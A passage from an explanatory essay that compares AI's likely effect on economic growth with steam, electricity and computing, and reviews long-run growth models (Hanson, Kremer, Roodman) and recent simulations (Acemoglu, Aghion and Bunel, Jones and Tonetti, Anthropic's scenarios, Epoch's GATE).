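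AI may affect growth after a shorter delay because it starts from a larger base. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) notes that software production is already about 4 percent of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production reached that share only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. At that share, if productivity in making software grew 10 percent a year, it would add 0.4 points to economy-wide growth, about as much as steam did at its peak. Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to add as much as 1 point a year to US labour productivity growth in the long run. That would exceed any measured contribution from steam or electricity, but not computing's in its best years.

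A larger base removes only one cause of delay. Electricity was slow to take effect partly because firms had to rebuild their factories, and firms that adopt AI may need to reorganise just as thoroughly.

### What growth accounting leaves out

Growth accounting does not measure how much slower growth would have been without a technology. If nobody had built railways, investors would have put their money into alternatives such as canals. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore argued that only the second part of the calculation, the gain from supplying the technology more cheaply, counts as extra growth. On this view, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41 to 0.21 percentage points a year, and computing's from 1.50 to 0.72.

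Other omissions have the opposite effect. The estimates for steam and computing exclude spillovers, which economists have no agreed way to measure. Crafts thinks steam's spillovers were negligible before 1850, because inventors first developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They were probably larger later, when better engines made it easier to run big factories in cities.

Technologies also depend on one another. No computer works without electricity, but growth accounting attributes the gains from computers to computing rather than to electricity. A technology's measured contribution to growth can therefore fall even as the economy depends on it more.

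### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm is an investment, but statisticians usually don't count it as one. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this distorts measured productivity when a general-purpose technology spreads. It is too low while firms are reorganising and too high once the reorganisation starts to raise output, so its path resembles a J.

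Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each produce one unit of output a year. For three years, it moves five of them from production to redesigning its work around a new technology. Each year of redesign permanently raises each production worker's annual output by 0.03 units, starting the following year. In year 4, the five return to production. The last two columns also count the redesign as output, valued at what the five workers would otherwise have made.

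| Year | Measured output | Measured growth | Output including redesign | Growth including redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 95 | −5.0% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 97.9 | 3.0% | 103 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 100.7 | 2.9% | 106 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 109 | 8.2% | 109 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 109 | 0% | 109 | 0% |

Measured productivity falls in the first year even though the firm produces as much of value as before. In year 4 it jumps by 8.2 percent, mostly because workers return to production. The final gain is the same by either measure, and growth then stops. The pattern resembles the sowing and reaping in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, except that part of the slump here is only an effect of how productivity is measured.

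The distortion in measured growth depends on changes in how much firms reorganise. If firms always devoted 5 percent of their workers to reorganising, measured output would always be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. The J-curve therefore matters most at the start and end of a wave of adoption, when people are most eager to know whether a new technology is working.

Electrification fits this pattern only loosely. Factories first added motors to their existing equipment, and capital per unit of output rose in every major industry group from 1899 to 1909. It then fell in nearly all of them in the 1920s, after firms had learned to build factories around the motors. But statisticians recorded the motors as investment, so these figures do not measure how much unrecorded reorganising took place.

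The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because disappointing productivity figures may mean either that firms are making investments that will pay off later or that the technology isn't very useful. To tell the difference, economists need direct evidence of reorganisation, such as how many employees work on it and whether the firms that reorganised first are now ahead.

### Do the three belong together?

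Some economic historians doubt that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to form a useful category. Bekar and colleagues discuss the objections of Alexander Field, who points out that an invention with a single purpose, such as the cotton gin, can greatly raise productivity. He also argues that enthusiasts for the category get the history wrong, since the steam turbine rather than the dynamo made commercial electric power possible.

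Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge, so no single machine has to be decisive. They defend the category as a useful simplification, much as economists group very different companies as monopolies. This is reasonable for theoretical models, but it does less to justify forecasts. Steam's delay was twice as long as electricity's, and computing's peak contribution was almost four times that of either steam or electricity. Three such different cases give little indication of the size or timing of AI's effect.

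Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. A patent usually cites the earlier patents it builds on, so patents for a general-purpose technology might be expected to draw citations from many industries. Moser and Nicholas found that electrical patents drew citations from a narrower range of industries than patents in some other fields, such as chemicals, and received fewer citations over a shorter time. They concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

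Bekar and colleagues object that patent citations are a poor measure of how widely people use a technology. The inventor of a new vacuum cleaner has no reason to cite a patent on electricity, and much of the redesign of factories was never patented. The data also left out computers and communications, two of electricity's most important uses. These objections are persuasive, since hardly any industry could have operated without electricity between 1976 and 2002, the period the citations cover. But they also argue that failing to find the right characteristics can never prove that a technology is not general-purpose, which makes the label so hard to refute that it is of little use for predicting growth.

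Others have tested the category of general-purpose technology by looking for a slowdown followed by a surge. Bekar and colleagues do not generally expect either, and they point out that railways, iron steamships and biotechnology show no clear pattern of this kind. The results also depend on the dates chosen for each era. One study that finds the pattern for electricity ends the electrical era in 1930, before many of electricity's uses existed.

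### What the steady growth rate implies for AI

US output per person grew at a steady 2 percent a year as electricity and computers spread, which is the best historical evidence that AI will leave the growth rate unchanged. Steam is less certain evidence, because the 2 percent record begins around 1870, after steam's contribution to British productivity growth had peaked. British productivity growth had risen substantially by then, and steam directly accounts for at most about half of the rise. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, instead attributes the lasting change to a new method of invention, which would make the Industrial Revolution a change of growth mode.

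Growth also varied more from decade to decade than the long-run average suggests. US output per hour grew by about 1.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1909, 3.3 percent from 1948 to 1973 and 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1989. The fastest growth came after electricity spread rapidly through manufacturing and before computers raised productivity the most. Growth eventually returned to about 2 percent, but new technologies may still have affected it for decades at a time.

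None of the three technologies replaced human judgement, although computers took over calculation and record-keeping. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually, but that AI able to replace human labour in most areas would more closely resemble the arrival of farming or industry. The history of steam and electricity provides little evidence about that possibility.

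Computers are a closer precedent for AI than steam or electricity. Bontadini and colleagues classify all three, along with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, as general-purpose technologies, but they classify only computing and deep learning as inventions in the method of invention too. Computing made researchers more productive in almost every field, yet the surge in growth it brought ended within a decade. This is strong evidence against expecting AI that only helps researchers to accelerate growth lastingly.

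Growth might also have fallen without new technologies. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, everything except computing contributed only about two thirds of a percentage point a year to labour productivity growth from 1974 to 2001. Growth would probably not have fallen that far without computers, because the money and engineers would have gone into other things. But even if Fogel's approach is right and only the gains from making computers more efficiently count, without those gains labour productivity would have grown by about 1.7 percent a year in the late 1990s instead of 2.4.

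By the same arithmetic, if computing's earlier gains ran out and everything else still added two thirds of a percentage point a year, AI would have to add about 1.3 points a year to keep labour productivity growing at the old trend of 2 percent. That is nearly as much as computers added in their best years, and AI would have to keep adding that much for the trend to continue.

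## Long-run data: past changes in the growth rate

Growth rates have changed enormously over periods much longer than the 150 years of steady US growth. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took many thousands of years. Researchers disagree about whether the growth rate jumped a few times or rose continuously, and the two views lead to different expectations about AI. Most of their figures are for total world output, and most of the growth in output before 1800 came from population growth.

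### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson fitted his growth modes to 54 estimates of world output, starting in 2 million BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, but Hanson replaced the oldest ones. He treated each mode as a part of the economy that grows at a constant rate, and first added the parts together. A fast-growing part then has little effect on total growth until it becomes a large share of the economy. Suppose one part grows by 5 percent a year and the rest does not grow. While the growing part is 1 percent of the economy, total output grows by 0.05 percent a year. Once it is half, total output grows by 2.5 percent.

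The sum needed four parts to fit the data. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no familiar stage of history and seemed to be there only because industry took over from farming gradually. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible formula, which has a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of an older and a newer mode. When a is 1, the formula adds x and y. A larger a makes the change between modes more sudden, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. Three modes combined with this formula fit the data slightly better than four modes added together.

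| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum | Growth in output, sum | Doubling time, flexible formula | Growth in output, flexible formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 420-fold | 224,000 years | 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 180-fold | 909 years | 190-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 9-fold | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 79-fold so far | 6.3 years | 590-fold so far |

In the flexible version, farming replaced hunting suddenly (a is 2.4), perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry took over much more slowly (a is 0.09) and did not become the larger contributor until 2020. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming.

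### The next growth mode

Hanson then assumed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He also included the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. The hunting economy doubled roughly 150 times as fast as that. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, it will double world output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

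He illustrated this with a hypothetical new mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent, for example from 4 to 4.24 percent. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. There would be almost no warning of such a change in growth statistics.

The date of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. If each mode ends after multiplying output by a similar factor, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote. A slightly different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Someone in 1700 who knew only the hunting and farming modes and used the same method would have predicted that industrial output would double every 3.7 years, not far from the 6.3 years in Hanson's fit, but would have put the start of the industrial mode after AD 3200.

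Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data from before 1900 and predicting the growth of world output over the following century. Output actually grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase, and the flexible version, which he prefers, predicted a 22-fold increase. Industry was already well established by 1900, so the test does not show that either model could predict a new growth mode.

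The forecasts have also changed considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The final version of the growth-mode study gives a doubling time of days, though Hanson writes that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this.

### A model of machine intelligence

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a separate model that does not rely on past jumps in the growth rate. It starts with a standard growth model in which output depends on labour, computers, other capital and general technology. At first, computers only help people work. Once computers are cheap enough, firms also use them in place of people, and the supply of labour no longer depends on population.

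Hanson assumes that population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines replace workers and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. Growth rises so much because labour initially matters about twelve times as much to production as computers do. Once computers take over that work, their falling price lowers the cost of a large part of production rather than a small part.

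The result holds under some less favourable assumptions. If a fifth of labour's original role remains exclusively human, output doubles every 27 months. If computer prices halve only every ten years, the same equation gives growth of about 12 percent a year, still far above any rate a leading economy has sustained. In a version where technology improves with experience, growth can accelerate without limit.

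This model supports the idea of a new growth mode, but its doubling time of 18 months is more than 30 times as long as the 2.3 weeks that Hanson extrapolates from history. Hanson defended the model's fast growth by citing his 1998 historical projection. Its median forecast was a change to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, which did not happen.

### One continuous acceleration

Other economists see the same history as a single process that gradually sped up. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that better technology produces more food, and that population then grows until income per person is back at its old level. He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce new ideas twice as fast. Together, these assumptions imply that population grows at a rate proportional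 to its size.

The data fit this roughly until the 1960s. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, world population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, while its growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045 to 2 percent a year. Kremer also compares societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people later grew faster in both technology and population, which is better evidence for the mechanism than a curve fitted to world totals.

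Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies a similar idea to world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out random shocks and a small rate of decay, his equation is:

growth rate = s × output^B

The growth rate is constant if B is zero and rises as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent and takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into about 63 years, which is why the equation leads to infinite output at a finite date.

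In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) adds random shocks, such as plagues, to a growth model and lets their effects carry forward into later growth. Infinite output is virtually certain in the fitted model, with a median date of 2047, though he had hoped the shocks would make it merely possible. He doesn't take this result literally, noting that real innovations take time to spread and that energy and natural resources are limited. When he adds resource depletion to a related model, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

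An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### What each reading implies for AI

Davidson argues that if growth accelerated because more people produced more ideas, AI matters mainly as a replacement for the people not born because birth rates fell. But this undermines the 2047 date, because extending the old curve assumes that something has already replaced those people. Growth would accelerate only once AI could replace them, so the timing would depend on AI rather than on the curve.

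If growth instead comes in distinct modes, 150 years of steady growth is normal and gives little information about whether another jump is coming. AI is a natural candidate for the next mode, but the historical pattern does not identify it as the cause. A jump could also be far larger and more sudden than the continuous view implies.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that either reading answers the objection that very fast growth would break a constant historical pattern. It treats the case as somewhat weaker if it rests on growth modes, since there is no strong reason to expect them to follow a regular pattern in size or timing. Two previous jumps also cannot rule out the possibility that the jumps are over and steady growth will continue.

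### How good the figures are

In *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course in economic history, DeLong (2026) describes his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". For most of the period nobody recorded output, so economists infer it largely from population. Ashraf and Galor (2011) provide some justification for this, finding that before 1500, more productive land and better technology had no significant effect on income per person, as Malthus's theory predicts. But the population figures are themselves estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplies many of them, acknowledged that they had occasionally just guessed.

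The studies also share much of their data. Kremer took most of his early figures from McEvedy and Jones. DeLong used Kremer's, and Hanson used DeLong's. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also took population figures from Kremer. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, the other main source for world output, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Agreement between these studies is therefore weak evidence that the figures are right.

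Hanson's hunting mode has the least support. It depends on two population estimates, for about 2 million BC and about 750,000 BC. Roodman points out that the older estimate comes from genetic evidence about people's direct ancestors, who may have been only some of the people alive then. The later estimate is half a million people, but the land area and population density behind it imply nearly 10 million.

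DeLong quadrupled his estimate of total output growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries, when goods also improved. This adjustment accounts for two of the roughly nine doublings in Hanson's industrial mode.

None of this casts much doubt on the broad pattern. If there had been ten times as many people in 2 million BC, the hunting economy would have doubled about every 370,000 years instead of every 230,000, which is still hundreds of times slower than farming. When Roodman raises or lowers his oldest figures by a factor of almost three, with smaller changes to later ones, the median explosion date moves only to 2043 or 2050. But forecasting a doubling time in weeks requires much more precise data than showing that growth has sped up.

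The choice of what to measure matters more. Roodman's model gives a median explosion date of 2175 when fitted to population, but it fits output per person badly. In a typical simulated history, income per person becomes infinite before 6600 BC. The evidence for smooth acceleration is therefore weakest for output per person, the measure that economists use for frontier growth.

### Testing the curves

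Hanson's curves fit his data much better than a smoothly accelerating one, with an average error of under 2 percent compared with 10 percent. But they also have more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel doubts that any model with one variable and a few fixed parameters could describe 10,000 years of varied history. He rejects the claim that growth was proportional to the size of the economy and argues that Kremer's main regression shows little more than a rise in growth.

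In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replies that testing for exact proportionality is too narrow, because it requires B to be 1, while growth accelerates towards infinity whenever B is above zero. He also argues that a fit means little unless the researcher states what kind of errors the model allows. Otherwise even the Manhattan skyline fits history, because any difference can be counted as error. A correct model's errors should look random. Kremer checked for this, but Hanson and most others did not.

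When Roodman fits his model only to earlier data, it partly fails to predict later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories. Output was also unusually high relative to the model's predictions in 1870 and 1913, and has been unusually low since 1990. Roodman therefore accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past. He adds that the data are so poor that advanced statistics may be no more informative than verbal argument.

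Both models also overstate recent growth. Hanson's flexible version implies that world output grew 5 to 6 percent a year between 2000 and 2020, and Roodman's median date of 2047 corresponds to growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. Actual growth averaged about 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's allowance for better goods would add about 0.7 percentage points, which is less than half of the gap for Hanson's model.

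World totals may not show whether growth jumped or accelerated smoothly, because they would rise smoothly even if each region changed suddenly but at a different time. According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, the people of Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, grew cereals while almost everyone else still hunted and gathered. Roodman's favourite part of Garfinkel's essay is its radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in several regions. Such evidence could do more to settle the question than fitting another curve to the same world totals.

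### What caused the industrial growth mode

Neither kind of curve shows what made growth speed up. Hanson's equations don't include specific causes such as ploughs, engines or scientists, and he named the modes by matching their dates to known events. For AI, the important question is whether industrial growth came from a general-purpose technology or from a new way of gaining and applying knowledge, which then produced many such technologies.

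Steam's measured contribution to growth was small and came late, although it is the obvious technology to credit for the Industrial Revolution. If one powerful technology were enough to start a growth mode, it would also be hard to explain why electricity and computers did not start new ones.

Hanson looked for activities that grew at the new rate before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. He suggests that the industrial mode may have come from networks of specialists who shared written knowledge, whereas farming societies mainly spread seeds and tools. This fits Crafts's view that the lasting change was a new method of invention. Steam, electricity and computers would then be products of the industrial mode rather than its causes.

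Hanson calls this evidence weak, with good reason. Different measures of science give doubling times from 10 to 20 years, so at least one was likely to match. The number of journals could also grow quickly because there were few to begin with. Journals may have spread because Europe was getting richer for other reasons.

A third explanation is Kremer's theory that a larger population produced more ideas, so no new method was necessary. Roodman's results are evidence against explaining the take-off by population and output alone, since nineteenth-century growth was faster than the size of the economy would predict. But theories that also include education and falling birth rates can produce a sudden take-off without a separate scientific cause.

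If the industrial mode began mainly because specialists shared knowledge, AI is another product of that mode, like steam power, as long as it remains a tool those specialists use, however good it is. AI would be comparable to industry as a whole only if it changed how knowledge grows. It might do so if AI systems could choose problems, test their answers and pass the results to one another without waiting for people to train, read and publish. If the main cause was instead the number of people, AI could start a new mode without any new method, by adding enough researchers. Studies of AI in research can test whether either is happening, but the long-run data cannot.

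If AI starts a new growth mode as industry did, output might not speed up at once. British labour productivity was still growing very slowly in the early nineteenth century, more than a century after scientific journals had begun to multiply. In 1750, the early signs of the new mode were in journals and barely showed in output. But many other things were also growing quickly then and later slowed down, so rapid growth in AI research or computing would not by itself show that a new growth mode had begun.

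## Calibrated simulations of AI and growth

Historical growth rates cannot show what AI will do to the economy, so some economists simulate it. They calibrate a model by choosing its numbers to match known facts, such as workers' share of income, and then let AI take over more of the work. The results differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies published forecasts to US GDP and finds that the gap between them nears a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

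### The same formula with different inputs

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and then Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used one formula to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years:

gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × cost saving × labour share

An exposed task is one that AI could do or help with. Multiplying a saving on wages by the labour share gives the saving for the whole economy. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs.

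| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Productivity gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about three of them produce the tenfold difference. Substituting only Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposed tasks would triple Acemoglu's ten-year gain to 2.0 percent. Substituting only their figure for profitable tasks would raise it to 1.4 percent, and only their cost saving, to 1.0 percent.

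Both forecasts date from 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks, and Acemoglu's figures for exposed tasks and cost savings now look low. His result could still be right if firms adopt AI slowly, since only the tasks they hand over to AI contribute to growth. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that AI takes on 30 percent of all work within ten years (60 percent times 50 percent). That looks more plausible than it did in 2024, but it depends as much on whether firms adopt AI as on what AI can do.

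The formula cannot describe a new growth mode, whatever its inputs, because it adds up savings on a fixed list of tasks and has no term for AI's effect on research. The result is a level effect, and the MIT Stone Center warns that the yearly rate does not apply after the period ends. Even if AI did every task at no cost, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a gain of only 57 percent, though the formula is an approximation for small changes.

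### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti start from what automation did in the past. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take this value from a review of studies of capital and labour, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher.

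Data on computers also support a low elasticity. Even as chips became far more powerful, the share of US business income going to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so many more of them that the share would have risen.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure past automation. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are, and to estimate the share of each task that machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

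Switching to a machine brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If both cost $20 at the time of the switch, and the machine then improves by 3.6 percent a year while the worker stays the same, the machine does the job for $14 after ten years.

For the whole economy, the calculation is:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

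The baseline includes people's own improvement and everything else that raises productivity. From 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, the capital share averaged 35 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying the capital share by this difference gives about 1.3 points, so the baseline was roughly zero and nearly all the growth came from machines improving at tasks they had taken over.

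Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The automated third of tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would then have made little difference, and productivity growth since 1950 would have been at least 87 percent lower.

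This figure is sensitive to its assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1, it drops to 57 percent. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for that case. They also assume that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly without new tasks to use them on, which they acknowledge may not be true. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

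If the finding is roughly right, it supports both views. The historical growth rate of 2 percent already depended on constant automation, so AI might be needed just to maintain it. But if growth comes from automating tasks, automating them faster should raise the rate.

### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti use software to show how strongly weak links can limit growth. Suppose AI could supply an unlimited amount of everything that software does today. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises to this multiple of its old level:

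(1 ÷ (1 − share of GDP))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is one, so unlimited software raises output to 1 ÷ 0.98 times its old level, a gain of about 2 percent. The table also includes a more ambitious case, in which AI supplies unlimited cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
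|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At 0.3, the value they prefer, the gains are less than 1 percent and less than 20 percent.

These gains come from having more of what people already use. Software's 2 percent share reflects the tasks it does now, and the relevant share would be much larger if unlimited software could also take over accounting or legal work. The calculation also assumes that workers stay in their current jobs, but if AI did all cognitive work, office workers could move to the remaining tasks. If cognitive workers, other workers and capital each earn a third of income, and the cognitive workers, half of the workforce, all change jobs without losing any productivity, then with an elasticity of 0.5 output would double instead of rising by half. A programmer could not become an electrician that easily, so the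 true gain would probably be between 50 and 100 percent.

### A slow acceleration and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their simulations, research uses the same goods and machines as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up research, which in turn improves the machines. They run the simulations with two sets of parameter values.

If AI follows past patterns, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than on the old trend.

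In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, when machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation starts around 2020 with growth at twice its actual rate, so the United States has not been on this path. AI could still move the economy onto it later, which would delay the explosion.

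The slow simulation ends in something far from business as usual. Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the loop between automation and research. Above one, growth accelerates without limit. Below one, it settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth = strength × population growth ÷ (1 − strength)

The loop has a strength of 2.06 in the computer-industry simulation and 0.95 in the one where AI continues past patterns. In the second simulation, with population growing by 1 percent a year, growth per person eventually reaches 19 percent. This takes well over a century because the loop is so close to the threshold and weak links slow growth.

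That result also depends on ChatGPT's estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for calculating the strength of the loop, which is (0.5 + 1.43 × the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year) / 3. If machines took over 0.85 percent of remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7 percent, the strength is about 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3 percent. Whether the model predicts an eventual new growth mode or a slowdown can therefore depend on one poorly measured number, even though the two paths would look similar for decades.

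The estimates have also changed as the paper developed. The table compares the January 2026 version, the 29 March version and Jones's slides of 1 May.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth lost without automation after 1950 | essentially all | 87% | – |
| Gain over the old trend by 2060, past patterns | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, whole economy like computers | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

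A newer version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November. In the revisions so far, growth still accelerates slowly if past patterns continue, but the individual figures deserve little weight.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios cover a much shorter period. Korinek and colleagues choose how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves, and the model calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The unemployment figures in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and the inputs come from the MIT Stone Center.

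| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | little changed | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that uses AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. The extreme scenario assumes the same share as Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Its productivity gain is about twice theirs because AI saves about twice as much on each task, and the gain arrives in six years instead of ten.

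Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet and says that the extreme one would probably need AI systems that improve themselves. The model does not include this self-improvement and takes the speed of AI progress as an input. Automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent in every scenario, because physical tasks still limit research. Korinek and his co-authors say this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

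The extreme scenario also cannot show whether fast growth would last. Growth reaches about 15 percent in 2030 because firms hand over a lot of cognitive work to AI in a few years. If they then ran out of such work and robots could not do the rest, growth would fall again, though output would stay far higher than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and his co-authors stop at 2030 largely because their model does not include rapid progress in robotics.

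They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Feeding the median answers into the model gives results close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what the public expects, so this match is not independent evidence that the scenario is right.

Anthropic, which sells AI, employs both Korinek and Jones. According to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of Jones's essay (Jones 2026), he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. The company first approached him after he had finished the essay. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the modest scenario does little to promote AI. But Jones wrote both this paper and the weak-links simulations, so their shared emphasis on weak links does not come from two separate teams.

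### Epoch AI's GATE model

The research group Epoch AI built GATE to connect economic models with forecasts of AI progress. Growth accelerates much more easily in GATE than in Jones and Tonetti's model. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it can do between 50 and 70 percent.

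This is compatible with the finding that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than 20 percent, because that finding measures the total gain in output rather than its annual growth rate. A 20 percent gain that arrives within one year is 20 percent growth for that year. In GATE's simulations, AI automates work within a few years, while in Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past patterns, automation takes many decades. GATE also assumes that tasks are less complementary, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, and that workers can move to the tasks AI leaves to people.

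Potlogea and Ho tested three assumptions that might slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three combined, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

But GATE's predictions for the near future are far from reality. In its default simulation, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. World output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. When they assume that investors are uncertain and that developers capture only part of the value, the optimal investment is still about 15 percent of world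 output. They cannot identify the main reason for the gap.

Investors may be missing an enormous opportunity, or they may know about obstacles that GATE leaves out. The model includes no delays while firms learn to use AI and does not treat robots separately, but it also leaves out growth in total factor productivity, which would make growth faster. GATE is useful for showing that large accelerations do not require full automation, but its dates are not credible. Potlogea and Ho are similarly cautious, and think that people who are nearly certain either way are overconfident.

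### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth models allow double-digit growth. They list five assumptions that they think would all have to hold for it to happen within 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
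4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a great deal of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

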